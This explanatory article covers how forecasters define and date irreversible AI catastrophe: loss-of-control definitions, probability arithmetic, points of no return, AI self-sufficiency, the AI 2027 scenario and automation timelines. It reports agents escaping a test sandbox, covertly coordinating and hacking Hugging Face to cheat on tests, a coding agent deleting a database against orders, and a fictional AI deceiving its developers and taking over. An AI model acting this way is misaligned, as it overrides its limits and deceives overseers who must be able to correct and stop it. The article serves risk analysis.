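# When AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe, and whether many possible routes make it likelier

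## What counts as an irreversible AI catastrophe, and what does a forecast of one say?

An irreversible AI catastrophe is a disaster that AI causes and humanity cannot recover from. Human extinction is the clearest case. Another is a world where people survive but AI systems decide what happens, and nobody can change that. Researchers, AI companies and professional forecasters have tried to estimate how likely such an outcome is and when it might come, and their estimates differ widely. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, reports that experts disagree about whether people will lose control of AI within several years. Some find it implausible, some find it likely, and others give it a modest probability but worry because the stakes are so high.

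This disagreement is partly about AI and partly the result of people forecasting different events, since "losing control of AI" can mean anything from an agent deleting a company's database to human extinction.

### Four outcomes that often get merged

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control. It can be temporary, but it is irreversible if people cannot regain control. Disempowerment means that people survive but no longer decide what happens to their world. Mass death and extinction are defined by how many people die, regardless of who or what holds power afterwards. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future possibilities.

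| Outcome | Do people survive? | Can they regain control? | Is it an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary loss of control | Usually, though many could die | Yes | No |
| Permanent disempowerment | Yes | No | Yes, if it drastically narrows humanity's future |
| Mass death | Some do | Sometimes | Only if the survivors never recover |
| Extinction | No | Nobody is left to do so | Yes |

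The rows overlap. An AI system could help start a pandemic that kills millions before engineers shut the system down, which would be both mass death and a temporary loss of control. Mass death could also happen without a loss of control if a person used an obedient AI system to build a weapon. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction. Gruetzemacher expects such cases to range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, locked in indefinitely.

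Disempowerment is the hardest of the four to define. One way it could happen is a takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power against human wishes. But Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, distinguish losing control of AI systems from losing control of what happens to us, and note that writers often assume one leads to the other without explaining how. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because AI has disrupted the arrangements they relied on. They also treat control as a matter of degree, so a group can lose it over small things while keeping it over large ones.

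Unlike human extinction, human disempowerment has no agreed test, so two forecasters who both put its probability at 20% may be using very different thresholds for what counts.

### Definitions that turn on recovery

The *Singapore Consensus* reserves "loss of control" for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". The definition covers both people passively ceding control, for instance by handing over decisions until they can no longer take them back, and AI systems actively undermining the measures meant to restrain them, in pursuit of their own goals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, keeps this definition and adds that people might also lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems, or as AI systems slowly accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence. Its contributors still judged AI's capabilities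 insufficient for such a loss of control.

Other definitions of loss of control use different thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but does not require the loss to be lasting. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, whose wording Gruetzemacher adopts, requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". A forecaster could conclude that loss of control has already happened many times by reading the European wording literally, or that it has never happened by using the Singapore wording, without changing any beliefs about AI.

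Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to bring order to this in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They proposed three degrees:

- **Deviation**: an AI system causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily. A coding agent that wiped a live database after its user had told it to change nothing is one of their examples.
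- **Bounded loss of control**: the damage is great and containment is difficult, perhaps very expensive, but possible.
- **Strict loss of control**: the damage is of the greatest possible severity and permanent, as in human extinction.

The three degrees are based on two measures, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to halt any destructive process it has already started. To apply these measures to real cases, the team reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of lost control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their cost in dollars. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion.

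Stix and colleagues put the line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. This is the $1 billion cost, adjusted for inflation, at which a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. The upper boundary of Bounded loss of control is existential catastrophe. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded, and the other four, all extinction scenarios, were Strict. Stix and colleagues would keep the term "loss of control" for the Bounded and Strict degrees, since none of the concrete scenarios fell below the $1.4 billion line.

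The scheme usefully separates a deleted database from the end of humanity, but it is weaker on irreversibility. Persistence is difficult to price, so the team used the same dollar figure for it as for severity, and their two-dimensional chart really has one dimension. They argue that the two measures roughly coincide for the scenarios they plotted, and perhaps they do. But an outcome could do little financial damage and still be permanent, such as a world in which AI systems run a thriving economy and people have no say in it. The team left human disempowerment out of scope because it is so uncertain, so a reader who takes "Strict" to mean "irreversible" will miss one of the main irreversible outcomes.

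### A loss of control that people recovered from

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of computer actions by themselves, inside isolated virtual machines and with fewer safeguards than the company's public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents meant to work separately improvised a message board inside a shared software service, found a way onto the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. They were mostly trying to cheat on their tests by finding the answers, though most already had the correct answer and wrongly believed it would not be enough. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* likewise described an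 agent that pursued a benchmark too aggressively, which is quite different from seeking power.

People then regained control. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company closed the flaws, removed the intruders' foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs that day, traced the connection to Hugging Face the next, and quarantined the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of the model mainly responsible. The recovery was slower than these dates suggest, since the first note on the improvised message board dates from 12 May. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the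 activity in late May, but the warning did not reach those who later handled the response.

This incident was a loss of control under the European wording but not under the Singapore wording, because both companies had a way to regain control and used it. It probably counts as a Deviation on Apollo's scale, unless the eventual cost turns out to be enormous. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and reserved the phrase "real loss of control" for something that more capable models might make possible.

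The episode would have been irreversible only if those recovery steps had failed. OpenAI could end it because the agents were running on computers it could switch off. If a copy of the model had been running on machines that neither company could find, stopping the tests would have stopped only some of the agents. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI system from neutralising it because a contained system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again once the emergency measures end. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has sketched a related possibility in which "self-sovereign" agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks.

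Obstacles other than hidden copies can also prevent recovery. People may know where every machine is but be unable to switch any of them off, because food, power and money depend on them or because governments cannot agree to act. Or the AI system may be gone while the harm continues, as with a pathogen already in circulation. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) offers a practical marker for the general condition in its warning levels, which run from 0 to 5. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work, harm is occurring at scale and few options for containment remain. In July 2026 the corrective measures worked. The point of no return, when they stop working, might come before the disaster is visible, and how long before is a separate question.

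### The parts of a forecast

A usable forecast has an event, a deadline, a set of assumed conditions and a probability. Public statements about AI risk often lack one or two of these. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), gave a fairly complete forecast in a statement that Axios quoted. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the probability of this happening within the next decade above 10%.

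Hubinger's forecast is about extinction, so a future in which AI permanently rules over eight billion living people would not count. His probability for existential catastrophe of every kind should therefore be at least as high as his figure for extinction, and might be much higher. The deadline is about 2036. He states no conditions, so the figure is probably an average over everything that might happen before then, including governments deciding to halt AI development. He gives only a lower bound, "above 10%", which is compatible with both 11% and 60%.

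By contrast, Ball warns in the same article that a genuine loss of control is "entirely possible if we do not act". This warning includes an event and a condition but no date or number. It may well be true, but it is hard to see what could show it to be false.

Conditions do the most damage when they go unnoticed. "10% by 2035" and "10% if companies build superhuman AI" sound alike and are different claims. The second is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. For any events A and B, where B has some chance of happening,

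P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Two forecasters can both give a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2035 and still disagree about how dangerous superhuman AI is, because one may be assuming that it gets built and the other may not. Suppose both think there is a 50% chance that some company builds superhuman AI by 2035, and that no catastrophe can happen without it. If the first forecaster means a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2035 if it is built, her overall probability is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. If the second means 10% overall, he must believe that the risk by 2035 is 20% if it is built, which is twice her estimate.

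Two people can also agree that superhuman AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2035 if it were built in time, but disagree about how likely it is to arrive by then. If one puts the chance of arrival at 90% and the other at 20%, their overall figures are 9% and 2%. The whole difference comes from their timelines, meaning their probability distributions over the arrival date. On its own, the phrase "if companies build superhuman AI" sets no deadline, so even a catastrophe in 2070 would count.

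### Joining probabilities with AND and OR

Most forecasts of catastrophe combine several smaller judgements, mostly using two rules. In their simple form, both rules apply to independent events, where learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other.

The AND rule multiplies the probabilities of two events to give the chance that both happen. If a catastrophe requires that an AI system tries to escape human control (50% likely) and that the safeguards against escape fail (20% likely), its probability is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%.

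The OR rule gives the chance that at least one of two events happens, which is 1 minus the chance that neither does. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of producing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the chance of catastrophe is 19%. Adding 10% and 10% gives 20%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the 1% of cases in which both routes lead to catastrophe. Routes that share causes are not independent, so their combined chance would be different.

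In a conjunctive model, the outcome requires all of several conditions, while in a disjunctive model any one of them is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the probability of disaster is at most that of the least likely condition in a conjunctive model, and at least that of the most likely condition in a disjunctive one. These limits hold whether or not the conditions are independent. The entry's example of a conjunctive model is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's analysis of power-seeking AI, which has six conditions that must all be true. Its disjunctive example is the AI safety researcher Nate Soares's argument that any of several failures would be enough for ruin.

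Both forms are simplifications, and most real models mix them. The entry gives a small formula for a mixed case, in which disaster D happens if conditions C1 and C2 are both true, or if C3 is:

D = (C1 and C2) or C3.

In the example above, the attempted escape (C1) and the failed safeguards (C2) together have a probability of 10%. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a slow handover of decisions to AI systems that people later find they cannot reverse (C3). If the two routes are independent, the chance of disaster is 1 − (0.9 × 0.95), or 14.5%. A forecaster who considered only escape would have reported 10%.

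## When would it be too late to prevent the catastrophe?

The point of no return is the time after which people can do little to prevent a catastrophe. A ship too close to an iceberg to turn away is still undamaged, but its crew can no longer avoid the collision. With AI, years could pass between the point of no return and the catastrophe, and people might not know during that time that it was too late.

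Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), argued that AI forecasters should focus on the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That might happen years before AI systems are firmly in charge, which is how people tend to picture a takeover. The difference matters for choosing a career, among other things. Suppose AI systems will take power in ten years, but nobody will be able to stop them after year five. Someone who starts six years of training in AI safety today will finish a year too late to help prevent the takeover, even though it will still be four years away.

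Kokotajlo quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who had made the same point about existential risks in general. Ord recommended focusing on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than when the event happens. One of his examples was climate change, whose effects are so delayed that people could pass the point of no return long before the worst of them arrive.

### How it could be too late before AI takes power

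In one of Kokotajlo's three examples, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it isolated, but nobody knows how to align it with its developers' goals. Other developers will soon build their own versions, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. They will release theirs, and nothing could oppose an unaligned superhuman agent except another unaligned one. Kokotajlo thinks humanity has lost at that point, even if the conquest takes years.

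Another example involves no superhuman system. Companies build many weak, specialised AI systems into the economy, and AI's capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques do. By the time people want to slow AI down or keep it out of positions of power, so many businesses profit from it that political opposition to these restrictions is too strong. A campaign that started years earlier might have succeeded.

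In the remaining example, AI is good at persuasion but little else. Factions with plenty of money and data use it so effectively that every question becomes tribal, and nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. Alternatively, the community of people who work on AI risk might break up or get worse at working out what is true.

The isolated agent is the clearest case because the competitors' release dates set a hard deadline. Political opposition and poor public reasoning can both be temporary. For example, a bad enough accident might turn voters against AI companies within weeks. These two are points of no return only if a dangerous system arrives before politics recovers, so dating them requires estimating how fast AI will advance and how fast politics can change.

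Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that the point of no return would probably come before any sudden acceleration in the world economy that could serve as an obvious warning. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheap enough to replace many workers, and companies have to design new products, build factories and displace established competitors. Taking political power might require only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Even that might not be necessary, because an unsafe AI system could win by helping to persuade decision-makers that its safety training had worked, which plenty of respected people would already be telling them.

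Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not accelerate much until around 1850. This is only one precedent, and conquests by people over two centuries may be a poor guide to AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, still expected economic growth to accelerate first. He argued that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy a system widely before anyone builds a substantially better one. Kokotajlo called his own arguments inconclusive, but they give a reason not to rely on economic statistics as a warning.

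### Can a gradual loss have a date?

Some commenters on Kokotajlo's original post objected to treating the point of no return as a date. One of them said that how long you have to catch a falling ball depends on the strength of the net. A 1-kilogram ball gains about 10 units of momentum every second, so a net that can stop 20 units is useless after about two seconds, while a net twice as strong would work for about four. Similarly, a president who can order data centres to shut down would reach the point of no return later than a researcher who can only publish papers.

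The same critic argued that people lose influence gradually, over a very long time. On this view, someone who is pessimistic about AI should think that most chances to prevent a catastrophe have already passed. Some passed in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem, and others when OpenAI was founded. A takeover would be a physical event with a definite date, but the point of no return at best approximates a gradual decline.

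Kokotajlo had partly allowed for this at the end of his original post, where he noted that influence might fade over several years and that the decline might have started long ago. In his reply to the critic, he added that he measures the loss against the influence people have now. Earlier losses therefore do not count, and the point of no return comes when most of the remaining influence is gone.

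"Most" can be turned into a number. One way to define people's influence at time t is as the difference their efforts could still make:

influence at t = P(catastrophe if people stop trying at t) − P(catastrophe if they do their best from t onwards).

If these probabilities are 50% and 20% today, people have 30 percentage points of influence. They will have lost half of it when the difference falls to 15 points.

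This threshold gives a more useful date if influence disappears suddenly than if it shrinks gradually. If influence stays at 30 points for six years and then drops to 1 because a competitor releases an unsafe superhuman agent, a forecaster who sets the threshold at a loss of half and one who sets it at a loss of nine-tenths will both say year six. If influence instead shrinks by 20% a year, half is gone after about 3.1 years and nine-tenths after about 10.3, so the two forecasters could agree about everything that will happen and still give dates about seven years apart.

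Measuring from the present causes another problem. If influence shrinks by 20% every year, the date when half of the remaining influence will be gone is always 3.1 years away, because the forecaster starts again each year from a smaller amount. Measuring from a fixed year, such as 2026, avoids this.

Influence can also grow. Another reply to the post pointed out that people today are trying to shape outcomes they cannot see, and that they will be able to do more as they learn more. A frightening incident that people recover from, like the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, might make governments more willing to act. So influence could fall below half and then rise again. The true point of no return would be the last time it falls below half, and nobody can be sure at the time that it is the last.

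People can therefore forecast the point of no return by using a threshold for lost influence, as long as they also give a base year and say whose influence they mean. But a single date is only justified if influence collapses quickly. If it declines slowly, a range would be more informative, such as the years between losing half of it and losing nine-tenths.

### Why extinction could come later still

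AI systems that had already won might still need human labour, which would give them a reason to keep people alive. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a milestone called a completely self-sufficient AI population. This population consists of AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain them. It is completely self-sufficient if the AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

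To pass this test, the AI systems would have to keep the electricity on, repair buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch those into chips. Over time they would also have to find new materials and energy sources and protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Even an AI system that knows how to run a power plant would need robots at the plant to do it. Cotra thinks current AI is clearly not capable of all this.

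AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. But Cotra thinks they could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while people still did essential physical work. If so, the point of no return and the takeover could both come well before extinction. Takeover would also get easier with time. In a later issue of her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described a stage well past bare self-sufficiency, when human involvement makes AI production less efficient. She expects that by then every country will depend on a fully automated military, and that taking over would be trivial for AI systems that wanted to.

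Some kinds of extinction, however, don't require AI systems to be self-sufficient. A lack of self-sufficiency would only hold back AI systems that want to survive and understand what they depend on. Kokotajlo also considered AI systems that would want an existential catastrophe, and people who cause one by accident or on purpose. An engineered pathogen could in principle kill everyone while the power grid still needed human engineers, and the AI systems would then fail too.

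In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within 10 years, and in her January post she said it might happen within five. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

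Their disagreement is mostly about the physical world. Lee has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, and has found that such technologies always take longer than people expect. Six years before the discussion, he wrote about a small delivery robot that worked well and seemed about to be everywhere, but it still isn't. He thinks robots have nothing like the human hand, break down too often and cost too much to repair. He also doubts that AI systems would have all the knowledge they need. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

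Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this unwritten knowledge because automating chip production is so profitable, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by trial and error. She suspects that software limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do. She also thinks AI might skip ordinary robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Fast progress in programming or mathematics would not settle the argument, since Lee's main doubts are about hardware. Both would change their minds depending on how quickly companies improve humanoid robots and how many they build.

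Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI system makes all the important decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do as it tells them. He hopes that people would refuse, but he thinks such a society could exist a decade or more before robots could replace them. If he is right, people could be disempowered that long before AI systems could survive without them. Cotra worries that once AI systems need only thousands or hundreds of people, they could get by with a small group whom they had coerced or who had willingly changed sides.

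### The gaps in one detailed scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story of how AI might develop, with two endings. A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against them. The endings split in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives decides whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In the other ending, the company slows down and people stay in control.

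After the vote, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. By December 2027, senior politicians and military leaders are talking to Agent-5 for hours a day. AI 2027 describes this as "probably the last month" in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. People could probably still switch Agent-5 off if it tried to seize power openly, but they are losing the will to do it because Agent-5 is the best adviser they have ever had and the evidence against it is circumstantial.

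| Event in the "race" ending | Date | Time from the point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| Committee votes to keep using Agent-4 | October 2027 | 2 months before |
| Last plausible chance to keep control (point of no return) | December 2027 | – |
| People know that AI systems could overpower them | Late 2029 | About 2 years after |
| Start of the chapter titled "Takeover" | Early 2030 | Just over 2 years after |
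| AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons | Mid-2030 | About 2½ years after |

During 2028 Agent-5 directs the building of a robot economy, which produces a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace deal that replaces them with a single successor that secretly shares their goals. It waits until mid-2030 to kill people. By then the robot economy needs little human labour, which fits Cotra's argument about self-sufficiency.

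The takeover in this story is hard to date because the AI systems gain most of their power with permission from leaders they have deceived. Even in early 2030, they are still getting approval to build in areas where people live. This counts against the critic who thought that a takeover, unlike a point of no return, would have a definite date. The point of no return is not much easier to date. It had arguably come by October for the safety researchers who lost the vote, but the officials who could still have shut Agent-5 down had until December.

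The gap of two and a half years is an assumption that depends heavily on how fast robots improve and how patient the AI systems are. AI 2027 notes that the final system waits unusually long by human standards. The calendar dates are uncertain too. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that when they published the story, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their medians were somewhat later. They have since updated their forecasts.

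Still, any gap means that people have less time to prevent extinction than the period a forecast covers. Hubinger's forecast, for example, runs to about 2036. With a gap of two and a half years, people would have until about mid-2033 to prevent deaths at the end of that period. If the gap were ten years, it would already be too late to prevent them.

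## How do forecasters get from advanced AI to a date for losing control?

Nobody has data on irreversible AI catastrophes, but there is plenty of data on what AI can do. Forecasters therefore tend to work in two stages. They forecast when AI will reach a milestone, meaning a defined level of capability, and then estimate how likely people are to lose control once AI has reached it, and how soon. To combine the stages, they divide the future into periods in which the milestone might arrive and add up the results:

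P(loss of control by a deadline) = sum over all periods of P(milestone arrives in that period) × P(loss of control by the deadline, given that arrival).

Forecasters have built detailed simulations of when AI milestones will arrive, but they mostly rely on loose analogies and personal judgement to predict what happens afterwards.

### A simulation of AI improving itself

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is one of the most detailed of these simulations. It represents a leading AI company as AI takes over more and more of the company's research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, runs the model many times with different assumptions, and the spread of results gives a probability distribution for the date of each milestone.

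| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | AI can replace the company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
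| Superintelligence | AI is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first three milestones concern AI research. The group calculates the two broader ones only very roughly.

The central quantity in the model is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the company's algorithms. Once AI can write code, researchers can set up experiments faster. If AI also has good "research taste", meaning judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them, the company learns more from each experiment. Faster and more informative experiments lead to better algorithms, which raise effective compute, so the next AI system has better coding skills and research taste.

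Two things slow this loop down. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and the company has only so many chips for experiments. Once AI does all the coding, further improvement in its coding hardly helps, because the supply of chips limits progress. Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends largely on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

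Forecasts depend heavily on whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the last. If AI doubles the speed of research in six months and each further doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 19 months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, they take 13 years. The AI Futures Project's older model, from the time of AI 2027, had a median ratio of about 0.7. The project's newer model has a median of 1.2 under co-author Eli Lifland's assumptions, if research taste is the only thing improving. But the ratio was below 1 in 38% of his simulations, so the model still allows for a jump from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence within months.

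### Three ways to date the automated coder

To predict when an automated coder will arrive, the model requires an estimate of how much effective compute it would take. The original version based this estimate on task length. METR measures the length of software tasks by how long they take skilled people, then finds the length at which an AI system succeeds at a given rate, such as 50% or 80%. This length, called the time horizon, has grown exponentially for years, so forecasters can extrapolate it to the length that an automated coder would need.

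Nobody knows what that length is. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. At a steady doubling time of four months, it would take about three and a half years to get from the first to the second. The date also depends on whether the doubling time stays constant. Kokotajlo expected the doublings to get faster, and when he assumed a constant doubling time instead, his date for the automated coder became five years later, 2034.

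Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives in August. Their favourite was coding speed-up, or how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. A speed-up of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the excess over 1:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up today − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the speed-up is 2x today, that its excess over 1x doubles every five months, and that a 20x speed-up is required. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

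The date is sensitive to today's speed-up, which is hard to measure. An earlier METR study of developers found a speed-up of between 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported about 4x in an April survey. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as a rough lower bound. Using it instead of 2x, with everything else unchanged, moves the date to spring 2030.

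The other alternative was to extrapolate AI companies' revenue. The AI Futures Project had tried a crude version of this in December 2025, extending the trend until revenue made up most of the world economy. Leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and growth of 4.1-fold annually would take that to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group noted that revenue in every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off.

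The task-length, speed-up and revenue methods gave similar dates in August, which Lifland and his co-authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the same few people chose the thresholds for all three.

### How the dates moved

With Lifland's assumptions, the new model's first forecasts, in December 2025, had a median date for a similar coding milestone three to five years later than the group's older model. About two years of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all of the coding. Lifland then added about a year and a half to the model's median to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and for possible shortages of training data.

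During 2026 the dates moved earlier again.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave several reasons for the April change. METR had improved its measurements, and new AI systems had continued the fast trend of the previous two years. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him.

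The ranges around the medians are wide. In August Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of not arriving until after October 2070.

The largest change came in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that the superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone than the automated coder, would likely arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

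### The evidence from inside Anthropic

Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

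The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. On this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

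Readers cannot check that guess. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Even people who saw this evidence were unsure what it meant, since much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

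Lifland and colleagues translated METR's figures into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. This is roughly what you get by attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. They then used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
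| Extrapolate the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

These dates are close together, but all the methods depend heavily on data from one company. The February date also relies on keeping only the August simulations with a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, which produced the fastest progress, fewer than 4% of simulations met that condition. Keeping only these makes sense if the model is right and an unlikely outcome has occurred, but they could be a poor guide to what comes next if the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error in the model but reached no firm conclusion. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling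 mistakes, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the overall picture.

Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 is made "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it is not an overall probability. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown that delays it past 2027 is 25%. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%. Lifland and colleagues want such a slowdown, and if their forecast helps bring one about, the milestone could arrive later without the forecast having been wrong.

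### Is AI really speeding up research that much?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what it would take for AI to double the overall pace of AI progress. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Improving algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of how fast researchers work, so they have to work nine times as fast to triple it.

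Cotra's initial range for the speed-up at this step was four to nine times. She raised her estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with her estimate.

The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI makes researchers anywhere near this fast. He calculated that if it made each of them even seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount rather than go back to an older model, GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3x. The full benefit of AI is presumably larger, since the alternative in OpenAI's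 question was an older model rather than no AI at all.

Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic has probably given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, a possibility METR did not rule out. It would be odd for the company not to do so if AI were making them more productive. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling this computing power relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by 1.24x. The survey answers imply another 1.10x to 1.12x from AI's help. If the two effects multiply, they come to nearly 1.4x, about the same as METR's figure for all developers. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that much of the public evidence is compatible with a modest contribution from AI.

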